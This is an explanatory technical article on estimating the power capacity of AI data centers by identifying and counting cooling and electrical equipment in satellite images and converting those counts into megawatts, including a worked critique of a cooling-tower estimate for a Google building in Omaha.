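# Estimating the power capacity of AI data centers from cooling and electrical equipment in satellite images

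## What is being estimated and why equipment reveals it

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of the computers that train and run AI systems. The usual measure of its size is electrical power in megawatts (MW), because the power supply limits how many chips the site can run. Companies often announce the planned capacity of a finished campus but seldom publish how much power a particular building can use today. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment to report their power figures to a European database, but the Commission and the member states must keep the figures for single sites confidential and publish only national and EU-wide aggregates. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the capacity of a given site.

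One way to estimate a data center's power capacity is to use satellite images. They show much of the equipment that powers and cools the chips, though not the chips themselves. The amount of that equipment depends on how much power the chips can draw.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, because a server does almost no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Rasmussen's *Calculating Total Cooling Requirements for Data Centers*, a white paper for the equipment maker APC, sets a machine's heat output equal to its power consumption, except for routers that carry internet telephony. If a building's servers draw 100 MW, its operator therefore has to remove about 100 MW of heat. The machines that do this mostly stand outdoors, because they need outside air, and a careful operator buys enough of them for full load on a very hot day. Counting them therefore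 gives an estimate of the most power the servers can use.

The estimate assumes that the operator bought roughly as much equipment as the load needs. Spare units raise the estimate, and a building may already have all its cooling when only half its servers have been installed.

### From the chip to the outside air

AI hardware produces a lot of heat in a small space. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organization Epoch AI, an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (a cabinet of servers) holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kW. It stands a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. Large fans and air conditioners can cool the racks in other data centers, which commonly draw about 10 kW, but not racks as dense as these, which is why the cooling equipment extends outside the building.

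Modern AI halls use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, warms up, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the older method, air cooling. Small fans blow hot air out of the servers, and larger indoor units push that air across coils of cold water, which absorbs the heat. Both methods carry the heat to the building's water loop, and the roof hides everything up to that point from satellites.

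The water must then release its heat outdoors, and at least part of this process is visible in satellite images. There are two common ways to release the heat.

An air-cooled chiller is an outdoor refrigeration machine that looks from above like a rectangular box with many small fans. A refrigerant inside it absorbs heat from the data center's cooling water and evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outside air, and the fans pull air across the coils so that the vapor condenses and releases its heat. The electricity that runs the compressor also turns into heat, so the chiller releases more heat to the air than it takes from the water. Its cooling capacity is the amount of heat it takes from the water, and its heat rejection is the larger amount it releases to the air.

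A water-cooled chiller runs the same cycle but usually sits indoors in a mechanical room, where a single machine may handle 15 or even 20 MW. It passes the heat to a second water loop, which runs to a cooling tower on the roof or beside the building. The tower exposes the warm water to moving air, so some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An analyst can see the towers, which look like blocks with a few very large fans, but not the indoor chillers. Some sites also use dry coolers, which have coils and fans but no compressor and can cool the water when the outside air is colder than the water needs to be.

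The standard Amazon Web Services building is an exception to this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and expects it to become less workable as power densities rise.

### From the grid to the rack

Electricity travels the other way, usually arriving from the grid at high voltage, which a substation near the halls then lowers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide for analysts, describes American substations as open, flat, gray lots with steel frames, metal conductors and box-shaped transformers. In the United Arab Emirates and China, the same equipment is often inside its own building, in which case an image shows little more than a roof and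 perhaps some cables.

Cables, often underground, run from the substation to the halls, and smaller transformers at or near the building lower the voltage again. The current then passes through a battery backup, called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and on to distribution units that feed the racks. If grid power fails, the UPS carries the load briefly, until the generators start. The batteries and distribution units are normally indoors and out of view. The backup generators are outdoors, usually diesel machines in long, narrow boxes arranged in regular rows along the halls. The boxes lack the fans that mark cooling equipment.

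Some sites also generate their main power. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, was to start on on-site natural gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew. Other sites draw power from plants many miles away, which don't appear in images of the site.

The power path adds substation transformers, generators and turbines to the equipment that can be counted. Each tracks the servers' power less closely than cooling equipment does. A substation may also supply neighboring sites. Operators often size their generators for the site's full peak, but Epoch AI has found some sites with far less generator capacity, increasingly among the largest AI sites. Cooling is harder to undersize because servers can't run unless their heat is removed.

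### Which megawatts

IT power is the electrical power that a site's servers, storage and network equipment can draw at peak. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, electrical losses and everything else on the site. Both are capacities, meaning what the installed equipment could carry. Load is the power the site draws at a given moment, and it can be much lower.

The European Commission splits the first of these into "installed" demand and "rated" load. Installed demand is the total nominal power of the computing equipment in the rooms. Rated load is the most computing equipment, in kilowatts, that the site's power distribution and cooling can support. Equipment in the yard is evidence for the rated load, and only indirect evidence for the installed demand.

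The ratio between the site as a whole and its computers has a standard name, power usage effectiveness or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole facility / energy used by the IT equipment

Both energies are totals over a period, usually a year. At a PUE of 1.5, the rest of the site uses half a watt for every watt that reaches the IT equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that replacing server fans with liquid cooling can worsen PUE while reducing total electricity use, because the fans count as IT equipment.

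Epoch AI estimates capacity using what it calls peak PUE, the facility power capacity divided by the IT power capacity, because a yearly average is the wrong ratio for this purpose. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the yearly figure, since hot days require more cooling.

A hypothetical building with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has a facility power of 140 MW. Using the ratios that Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's GB200 designs, the servers account for about 88 of the 100 MW, including about 57 MW for the AI chips. Switches and other shared equipment account for the rest.

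That leaves 40 MW outside the IT equipment. As a rule of thumb, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assign 60–80% of such power to cooling, 15–30% to electrical losses and 5–20% to lighting and other uses, which here could be 28, 8 and 4 MW. The cooling system must then remove the heat from the computers, electrical losses and lighting, or 100 + 8 + 4 = 112 MW. This figure is rough because outdoor transformers release their heat directly into the air, while indoor pumps and fans add some heat. Most of the 28 MW used for cooling becomes heat at the outdoor equipment, so it doesn't add to the load. Cooling capacity therefore normally falls between IT power and facility power, and an analyst has to divide it by a factor somewhat above 1, the cooling overhead, to estimate IT power.

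Suppose that over a year the building's computers draw an average of 60 MW, while the whole site averages 75 MW and peaks at 100 MW. The PUE for the year is 75 / 60 = 1.25.

| Figure for the same building | MW |
|---|---|
| AI chips alone, at peak | 57 |
| Servers, at peak | 88 |
| IT power | 100 |
| Cooling capacity needed, without spares | 112 |
| Facility power | 140 |
| Highest draw of the whole site in the year | 100 |
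| Average draw of the whole site in the year | 75 |

A news story could report any of these figures as the size of the building. The same site can also seem busy or half idle depending on which of the last two rows is used, since its load factor (average draw divided by highest draw) is 75% and its utilization (average draw divided by capacity) is 54%. Energy Central's trade summary *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* gives a similar example, in which a site with a load factor of 90% might run at only about 72% of its true capacity. This implies that its highest draw is 80% of capacity. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) warns grid planners that the peak demand of new data centers is typically well below their stated maximum. Counting equipment can't show how much of its capacity a site uses, because a chiller looks much the same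 at half load as at full load.

A headline figure of "1 GW" (1,000 MW) is also ambiguous. If it means facility power, then at a peak PUE of 1.4 the computers get about 714 MW. If it means IT power, the computers get the full 1,000 MW and the site needs 1,400 MW. The site can power about 40% more computers in the second case.

Even two publications from Epoch AI use different measures of power capacity. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists five American sites due to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, including Colossus 2 (a site of Elon Musk's company xAI) and Stargate Abilene. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power instead. In November 2026, only one site on that list exceeded 1,000 MW, the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was at about 946 MW and Abilene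 at about 824 MW. Abilene's figure is consistent with more than 1 GW of facility power. For an earlier stage of the site, Epoch AI gives 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, and at the same ratio, 824 MW of IT power corresponds to roughly 1,150 MW of facility power.

Other sources define capacity differently. Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset*, which describes a commercial product, includes cooling and power conditioning in "power capacity". The figure also depends on the date and on which buildings are counted together. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is what it could draw in November 2026, while the plan for 2028 is 1,925 MW. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are near each other, by rule of thumb within 10 km.

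### Who makes the estimates, and what for

Epoch AI publishes its estimates with spreadsheets that show the calculations. Its database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 96, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI uses the cooling model when it has no better evidence. When it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it multiplies the number by the power per chip. It considers this method more trustworthy but can seldom use it. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write for, also uses satellite images, and sells its site-by-site model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence.

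The Federation of American Scientists' guide focuses on recognizing equipment and leaves the calculations to Epoch AI. Its author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

Some people use the estimates to follow the industry's growth. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Governments can use the figures to plan electricity supply or watch foreign construction, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one way to verify a future international agreement on AI. The most concrete result so far was in Memphis, where xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025, residents complained, and the company began to remove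 the extra ones. A satellite image from that October showed 12.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. The guide's answer, which seems right, is that the images can't show what is in the racks but can support a broad estimate of capacity.

The work goes in this order:

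1. Identify each piece of equipment in a sufficiently sharp image.
2. Measure the fans and the units.
3. Count the units, and the fans on each.
4. Convert the count into cooling capacity, then into IT power and facility power.
5. Cross-check against generators, substations, permits, company statements and chip counts.
6. State the range, and which of the two powers it refers to.

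## Choosing images and identifying the equipment

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a lower figure means a sharper image. Free images at 10 m are enough to tell when builders cleared a site. Counting the fans on a chiller requires an image at 30 centimeters (cm) or finer, and recent images that sharp usually cost money.

### What each resolution shows

The free 10 m images come from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites. A hall 200 m long and 60 m wide covers 120 pixels, so its roof is easy to see, but a chiller 12 m long and 2.5 m wide fills less than a third of one pixel. The Federation of American Scientists used a Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024 to check progress at the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced the next day that it had broken ground. The image showed the outline of the site and a dark line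 inside it, which fit the announcement. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

At 50 cm resolution, an analyst can recognize data halls, substations, rows of generators, blocks of cooling units and the large fans of cooling towers. Seeing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires a sharper image, and Epoch AI finds 30 cm or finer helpful for counting them.

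*Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lists the resolution of common image sources and how soon each can photograph the same place again. Satellite fleets have changed since then, so these revisit times are only a guide.

| Ground resolution | Source | Revisit time | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | 5 days | Land clearing, new roofs |
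| 3 m | Planet, paid | Daily | Progress of buildings and roads |
| 0.5–2 m | US government aerial survey (NAIP), free | 2–3 years | Halls and substations, and at the sharp end blocks of equipment |
| 0.5 m | Airbus's Pléiades satellites, paid | Daily | Blocks of cooling units, rows of generators, large tower fans |
| About 0.3 m | Vantor's sharpest WorldView satellites, paid | 2 days or less | Number of fans on a chiller |
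| 0.05–0.1 m | Planes, helicopters and drones | Whenever someone flies | Size of small fans, pipes, fan blades |

Epoch AI buys most of its images through SkyWatch, which sells existing images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus and can also arrange for new ones to be taken by satellite. It gets some aerial photographs from Vexcel through a similar service, SkyFi. Google Earth offers many sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date.

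Paid images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $15 per square kilometer, an image of a 4-square-kilometer campus would cost $60. The higher price per image suggests that buyers usually pay a higher rate or buy images that cover more land than they need.

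Even with a short revisit time, a satellite captures a sharp image of a site only if someone orders one and the sky is clear, so some weeks may have none. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page on xAI's first large site in Memphis, had five high-resolution images by June 2026, more than two years after construction began.

### What can spoil an image

Clouds and smoke block ordinary satellite cameras, especially in rainy regions. Free images may also be out of date. In July 2024, the Memphis utility marked the substations for Colossus on a Google Earth picture from April 2023. The picture was taken a year before construction started, so an analyst who assumed it was current would have found no data center equipment. Analysts should therefore report the image date with every count.

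Google Earth doesn't show the exact resolution of its images. You can roughly estimate it by zooming in on a parking lot and counting the pixels along a car. A 4.5 m car is 15 pixels long at 30 cm per pixel and 9 at 50 cm. Google Earth's default 3D view can also blur details. *Cooling Tower Identification Guide Supplement* (Yu, Fontenot and colleagues, 2021), a guide from California's health department, shows a hospital whose cooling tower fans were clear only with the 3D view off.

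Satellites often photograph a site at an angle, so buildings hide some of the ground behind them. The width of the hidden strip is the building's height times the tangent of the angle from vertical. For a hall 15 m high seen from 25 degrees off vertical, that is 15 × 0.47 = 7 m, enough to hide a row of generators close to the wall.

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the same 15 m hall casts a shadow 15 / tan(30°) = 26 m long, which can darken a whole equipment yard. A second image taken from another direction, or in summer near midday, usually fixes both problems. Shadows can also help, since the thin steel frames of a substation may be easier to recognize by their shadows than directly.

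### Counting fans and measuring them

Counting fans takes less detail than measuring them. Fans on large chillers are often about 0.9 m across, while Epoch AI measured 5.5 m fans on the cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The number of pixels across a fan is its diameter divided by the ground resolution:

| Ground resolution | Pixels across a 0.9 m fan | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan |
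|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 50 cm | 1.8 | 11 |
| 30 cm | 3 | 18 |
| 10 cm | 9 | 55 |

Suppose an analyst using an image with 30 cm resolution misjudges a fan's diameter by one pixel. The 5.5 m fan then seems to measure 5.2 or 5.8 m, an error of about 5% in diameter and 11% in area. The 0.9 m fan seems to measure 0.6 or 1.2 m, an error of 33% in diameter, and its calculated area is either 56% too small or 78% too large. An image at this resolution can therefore give a useful diameter for a large tower fan but not for a chiller fan.

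A satellite image with 30 cm pixels may show how many chiller fans there are. Counting them depends on the distance between the centers of neighboring fans, because the viewer has to distinguish the fans from the gaps. If that distance is 1.2 m, each fan and its gap span four pixels at 30 cm, three for the fan and one for the gap. At 50 cm they span 2.4 pixels, barely more than the two needed to see any repeating pattern, and the fans tend to merge into a gray strip.

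Even at 30 cm resolution, a gap one pixel wide can disappear when it falls across two pixels. Operators usually install rows of identical units, so the analyst can count the fans on several of them and use the most common count.

The analyst can also check the fan count against the length of the unit. Twelve fans spaced 1.2 m apart take up about 14.4 m. An error of two pixels is 0.6 m, half the spacing, so dividing the measured length by the spacing should still give the right count. This works only if the analyst knows the spacing, for example from the manufacturer's drawings of a likely model.

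### Telling the equipment apart

Much of the practical advice on spotting cooling towers comes from public health. Poorly maintained towers can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, so investigators search aerial images for towers during outbreaks. Yu and colleagues report on a 2019 survey of Orange County, California, that found more than 1,000 cooling tower fans. All were wider than 0.75 m, and they averaged 2.3 m, with some reaching 8 m. Fans on other equipment were usually under 0.6 m wide.

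That size limit works for offices and shops but can misidentify equipment at data centers, where a 0.9 m chiller fan would count as a small tower fan. The number of fans per unit is a more reliable clue. Most towers in the Californian guide have one or two large fans, while other cooling units of similar size have 8 to 12 small ones. The chillers at Stargate Abilene have 24 each.

According to *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tower fans turn more slowly than air conditioner fans and have wider gaps between their blades, so their blades look distinct in an aerial photograph while those of air conditioners blur. Seeing this difference requires a sharper image than most satellites provide. The CDC also notes that towers have water pipes, whereas air conditioners have air ducts or thin refrigerant lines. Water pipes don't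 distinguish towers from air-cooled chillers, which also send water to the building through pipes.

The following key covers the main equipment at a data center. Designs vary between companies and countries, so a match on two or three features is much better evidence than a match on one.

| Equipment | Shape from above | Fans | Usual position | Often mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Square or rectangular blocks, often joined in a row | One or a few large fans per unit, often 2 m or wider | On the roof or beside the hall | Dry cooler |
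| Air-cooled chiller | Long boxes in neat rows | Many small fans in a grid | Beside the hall or on the roof | Dry cooler |
| Dry cooler | Long, flat boxes, sometimes in very large arrays | Many fans covering most of the top | Beside the hall or on the roof | Air-cooled chiller, cooling tower |
| Diesel generator | Long, narrow boxes, some with exhaust stacks | Usually none visible | Regular rows along the hall | Battery or storage container |
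| Gas turbine | Larger machines with round exhaust stacks and square air filters | Usually none visible | Grouped together, facing the same way | Large diesel generator |
| Battery container | Identical containers in close rows | None, or a few small ones | Separate yard, often near a substation | Diesel generator, storage container |
| Open substation | Flat, gray lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | Usually none visible | Near the halls, where power lines or buried cables arrive | Switchyard |
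| Switchyard | Similar lot without transformers | None | Along the incoming power lines | Open substation |
| Substation inside a building | Plain rectangular building, perhaps with cables coming out | None, or small cooling units | Near the halls | Warehouse, office or small data hall |

Chillers and dry coolers are the hardest to tell apart. A chiller's compressors often sit underneath its fans, so the two can look the same from above. Dry coolers can also be mistaken for cooling towers, a mistake Epoch AI made at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

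Some cooling towers have their fans on the side, where a vertical image doesn't show them. Yu and colleagues recommend looking for a dark, grated top and then checking an angled view. *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (Barth, Menberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that towers with fans that push air in from the bottom or side account for up to 40% of the market. Towers can also stand under a grate or inside another structure, so a large building with no visible cooling may still have some and deserves a closer look.

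Transformers distinguish a substation from a switchyard, because only the substation changes the voltage. A switchyard routes power from one line to another, so adding its capacity to that of the substation it feeds would count the same power twice.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that substations in the United Arab Emirates are often indoors partly because of the heat. Next to the Ajman site, for instance, the local utility's power station is inside a white-roofed rectangular building. Noise or the use of compact, gas-insulated equipment may explain other indoor substations. Nearby power lines may indicate that a building contains a substation, but permits and utility maps are better evidence.

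The building itself needs a check too. A large, flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

### Making the count

The count starts with an outline around each building and the equipment that seems to serve it. Pipes, cables and distance help show which building a unit serves. Equipment that serves several halls should get its own outline, or it may be counted twice. Substations need particular care because they may also supply neighboring sites.

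Within each outline, blocks and rows are easier to count than single units. Suppose a hall has four blocks of chillers, each with two rows of ten positions, for a total of 80 positions. If six are empty and eight more chillers are still on trailers, the hall has 74 units installed and eight delivered but not yet installed. The analyst should record both numbers, along with the number of fans on each unit.

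Recording fans and units separately also avoids a common mistake with cooling towers. The Omaha building has seven towers with two fans each. Someone who counts each fan as a tower gets 14 towers, and then doubles the estimate of the building's capacity by giving each one the capacity of a two-fan tower.

Even experts disagree about what they see. *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which four epidemiologists searched the same 45 blocks of New York City for cooling towers. They took 55 to 125 minutes and found 269 to 375 towers, so the highest count was 39% above the lowest. Units in regular rows at a data center are much easier to count than towers on Manhattan rooftops, but a second person's count is still an easy way to catch errors. CDC advises searchers to divide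 the area into a grid and mark each find as "possible" or "probable". These labels also show which units the two people need to discuss.

Images from two or more dates show whether the operator is adding or removing equipment. An image of Colossus from October 2025 shows both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, a mix that the Federation of American Scientists called unique. Epoch AI's longer record suggests that the site was switching from chillers to towers. By mid-September 2025, the operator had removed some chillers and was adding large towers. Construction next to the towers was still under way in October, and by February 2026 the operator had disconnected or removed all the chillers. Adding up everything visible in October would have combined the old cooling system with an unfinished new one.

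Over the same period, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 MW in July to 268 MW in September. It raised the estimate back to 340 MW for November because it expected a third substation to be supplying the building by then. That substation had looked complete in September, but no connection to the building was visible. The February image showed red cables running between the two.

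Cooling units can also arrive long before they are needed. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a building that had 17 cooling units on its roof while its shell was still under construction. Such units are good evidence of what the owner plans to run, but they add nothing to the site's current capacity. A practical rule is to treat a unit as in service only if the building is finished, the unit is in its final position, and nothing suggests that its pipes or cables are missing. Many connections are underground or too thin to see, so some units will remain uncertain and should be counted separately.

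Containers in storage yards can also be mistaken for generators or batteries from above. At Colossus, white containers stood in an unpaved lot near the parking area, and the Federation of American Scientists judged them to be mobile units for storage or construction. The main clues that they aren't power equipment are their irregular arrangement and their distance from the hall.

If the type of a unit is still unclear, other sources can often settle it:

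- Older satellite images may show the equipment before a cover or roof hid it.
- Photographs from builders or news reports can show a machine from the side, where pipes, compressors and brand names are visible.
- Drone video can show the exact type of cooling and power equipment, and Epoch AI sometimes uses it for this purpose.
- Permit applications may include site drawings. Air quality permits often list the number and size of the generators, although a permit describes a plan that the builder may later change.

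Street-level pictures can help with smaller sites. Yu and colleagues used one to identify a barrel-shaped object as a small cooling tower, and used an angled view to work out that a suspicious structure was a car wash.

### How well computers find cooling equipment

Researchers have trained image-recognition models to do part of this work. Two measures of their performance are recall, the share of real units a model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

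Epoch AI cites *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (Barth, Schüppler and colleagues, 2023) as similar to its own cooling model. Barth, Schüppler and colleagues trained models to find air-cooled condensers and cooling towers in aerial images of Freiburg, Germany. They estimated cooling capacity from the number of condenser fans and the diameter of the cooling tower fans. In an industrial district, the models found equipment with 88% of the estimated cooling capacity, and 88% of their detections were correct. In the city center, they found 87% of the capacity, but only 77% of their detections were correct. The total capacity was also estimated from images, so these figures test the detection but not the conversion into megawatts.

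The newer Manhattan study uses far more data. Barth, Menberg and colleagues trained one model on images containing more than 300,000 labeled cooling units, at resolutions from 7 to 30 cm, and another to find the fans on each unit. The first model's average precision, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for cooling towers with fans on top, 0.82 for air-cooled condensers and 0.80 for towers with fans at the bottom or side.

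Measuring the detected units worked even better. For air-cooled condensers, the capacity calculated from the model's fan counts was within 1% of the capacity calculated from the true counts. For towers, the capacity calculated from the model's footprint measurements was also within 1%. But these are totals, so a fan missed on one unit can cancel out an extra fan counted on another. The researchers also used the test images to decide when to stop training, so results on new images may be somewhat worse.

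Image resolution is another reason for caution. The Manhattan study used images at 9 and 15 cm per pixel and corrected some detections by hand. A 0.9 m fan is ten pixels wide at 9 cm per pixel but only three in a good satellite image. The model also misses units under roofs and doesn't distinguish spare units from those in use.

TowerScout, a model that Wong and colleagues developed for outbreak investigations, detects only cooling towers. Its first stage marks and scores possible towers, and a second stage checks the doubtful ones. The model found 95% of the visible towers in New York and Philadelphia, which had supplied much of its training data, and 90% of its detections were correct. In Boston, which was not in the training data, it found 92% of the visible towers, and 81% of its detections were correct. The typical false alarms were other air conditioners, water towers and patio umbrellas.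 Some of the towers it missed were blurry, partly hidden or in shadow.

The model also took only 7.6 seconds to search the same 45 New York blocks as the four epidemiologists, and it marked 351 possible towers. For real investigations, CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease* reports a 98% time saving, from four hours to five minutes.

TowerScout did much worse in a search across Utah. *Results Update* (Neemann, 2023) describes how the state's mapping agency ran it on aerial images of towns and the areas around large buildings. The model made 6,324 detections with a confidence score above 0.5, but people confirmed only 1,561 (25%) of them. One likely reason is that most of the images contained no cooling towers, which left many more chances for false alarms. The test images from New York and Philadelphia, by contrast, came from addresses with known towers.

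An analyst who already has the outline of a data center is closer to the New York case. A model could mark the likely units within that outline, and a person could correct them. TowerScout would be less useful for measuring fans, because its test counted a detection as correct if the model's box overlapped the real tower at all. The Manhattan model is closer to what a capacity estimate needs, because it traces the outline of each unit and counts its fans. Neither study measured its model's accuracy on satellite images of large AI sites.

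Training a model to find the data centers themselves is harder, because they look like other industrial buildings from above and the model would need many labeled examples. The Federation of American Scientists describes this kind of search as still mainly a concept.

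## Cooling towers: from fan diameter to megawatts

A cooling tower consists of one or more compartments, called cells, each with its own water spray and usually one fan. A cell with a 5.5 m fan typically removes 7 to 8 MW of heat, so a tower with two of these cells removes about 15 MW. The exact figure depends on how much water flows through the cell, how much the water cools, and how much air the fan moves. Satellite images show the size of the fan but none of these quantities.

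### How a tower cools water

Pumps send warm water to the top of the cell, where nozzles spray it over a porous material called fill. The fill spreads the water out so more of it touches the air. A fan on top pulls outside air up through the falling water. The water that doesn't evaporate cools, collects at the bottom, and returns to the building.

*Cooling Tower Performance*, a technical paper from the tower manufacturer Marley, gives the example of a tower that cools water from 85 °F to 70 °F. For each pound of water, the air gains 15 British thermal units (Btu) of heat, about 13 of them from evaporation. Only about 1.3% of the water evaporates. The air warms just slightly, from 78 °F to about 81 °F, because most of the heat leaves as water vapor.

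The water in this example ends up 8 °F colder than the outside air because the limit for a cooling tower is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. The drier the air, the faster water evaporates from the cloth and the lower the reading. The wet-bulb temperature in Marley's example is 65 °F. According to ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, towers can cool water to within 4 to 5 °F of the wet-bulb temperature.

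A cooling tower must be very large to cool water close to the wet-bulb temperature. Engineers call the gap between the cold water temperature and the wet-bulb temperature the approach, and Marley notes that manufacturers don't usually guarantee an approach below 5 °F. A tower of a given size can remove more heat if the operator accepts warmer water. At the same approach, the tower removes less heat in cold weather because cold air can absorb less moisture. A tower's capacity in megawatts therefore applies only at a particular set of temperatures.

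### Capacity from the water flow

The heat that a tower removes equals the water flow times the temperature drop times the heat capacity of water. One Btu warms a pound of water by 1 °F, and a US gallon weighs about 8.33 pounds. A flow of one gallon per minute (gpm) is therefore about 500 pounds an hour, which gives:

Heat in Btu per hour = 500 × flow in gpm × temperature drop in °F

The industry measures towers in tower tons. Engineering ToolBox, a reference site for engineers, defines a tower ton as 15,000 Btu per hour, or 4,396 W, and equates it with a flow of 3 gpm. The formula shows that these two figures match only if the water cools by 10 °F:

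500 × 3 × 10 = 15,000 Btu per hour

For any other temperature drop, the capacity is:

Capacity in MW = (flow in gpm / 3) × 0.004396 × (temperature drop in °F / 10)

Manufacturers' ratings also depend on the wet-bulb temperature. JMP's guide *Cooling Tower and Condenser Water Design Part 3* gives the standard rating conditions as water cooled from 95 °F to 85 °F at a wet-bulb temperature of 78 °F. *The nominal cooling tower*, a conference paper from Burger Associates, uses the same water temperatures but a wet-bulb temperature of 70 °F.

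The first rating requires cooling the water to within 7 °F of the wet-bulb temperature, and the second only to within 15 °F. A tower that can handle 1,000 tons under the second set of conditions would handle considerably fewer under the first. An analyst who finds a rating in tons should look for the wet-bulb temperature beside it.

### Capacity from the fan

The heat that the water loses must end up in the air, so an analyst can also estimate capacity from the fan:

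Heat = fan area × air speed × air density × enthalpy gain

Enthalpy is the heat content of the air, including the heat stored in its water vapor. The gain of 15 Btu per pound in Marley's example is about 35 kilojoules (kJ) per kilogram.

Suppose the air passes through a 5.5 m fan at 9 m/s. This speed is plausible for a large tower but impossible to measure in a satellite image. The steps are:

1. The fan's area is π × 2.75² = 23.8 m².
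2. The airflow is 23.8 × 9 = 214 cubic meters per second.
3. A cubic meter of the warm, damp air leaving the tower contains about 1.1 kg of dry air, so the flow is 214 × 1.1 = 235 kg per second.
4. At 35 kJ per kilogram, the heat removed is 235 × 35 = 8,225 kW, or about 8.2 MW.

An air speed of 8 m/s would give 7.3 MW, and 10 m/s would give 9.2 MW. The enthalpy gain also varies with the weather and the water temperature.

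The same calculation can set an upper limit. Air can't leave the tower with more heat than saturated air at the temperature of the incoming hot water. Under JMP's rating conditions, the air enters with about 79 kJ per kilogram, and saturated air at 95 °F has about 129. The air can therefore gain at most about 50 kJ per kilogram, which limits this fan to about 11.8 MW however much fill the tower has. Removing 15 MW would require hotter water or faster airflow.

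### The Google Omaha building

Epoch AI tested its cooling tower model on the Google building in Omaha, which has 14 fans, each 5.5 m wide. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

Epoch AI then compared this estimate with a water flow of 144,480 gpm from a permit document, using the standard conversion:

144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

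The two results are within 1% of each other, which Epoch AI presents as a near-exact match, but the permit's flow covers two buildings while the model's estimate covers one.

The flow appears in NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google, according to Gonzalez's *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* (2023). The fact sheet lists 14 towers, seven at Building 1 and seven at Building 2. Each tower has two cells with a flow of 5,160 gpm per cell, so the 28 cells total 144,480 gpm.

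One building therefore has half the flow, 72,240 gpm. At a 10 °F drop, that is about 106 MW for the building and 7.6 MW per cell. The model's estimate is almost exactly twice as high.

Other evidence supports the lower figure. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Google Omaha* (2026), lists 79 MW of IT power per building. Cooling capacity is normally somewhat higher than IT power; 106 MW would be about a third higher, while 210.5 MW would be more than two and a half times the IT power. The fan calculation above also gave about 8 MW per cell, though it relied on an assumed air speed.

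It isn't clear why the model's estimate was so high. One possibility is a mix-up between cells and towers, since 15 MW is about right for one of these two-fan towers. Epoch AI also says it adjusted its cooling model using reference data. If that data included the Omaha flow as the figure for one building, the model may also overestimate cooling towers at other sites.

The fact sheet doesn't include water temperatures, so even the corrected figure depends on the assumption of a 10 °F drop. With the same flow, a larger drop means more heat:

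| Temperature drop | One cell (5,160 gpm) | One building (14 cells) | Both buildings (28 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °F | 7.6 MW | 106 MW | 212 MW |
| 15 °F | 11.3 MW | 159 MW | 318 MW |
| 20 °F | 15.1 MW | 212 MW | 423 MW |

A water temperature drop of about 10 °F fits the evidence better than the 20 °F drop that would make the model's estimate for one building right. The flow alone doesn't rule out a 20 °F drop, but such a drop would require much hotter water than the standard rating assumes, or much faster air. It would also give the building far more cooling than 79 MW of IT power needs.

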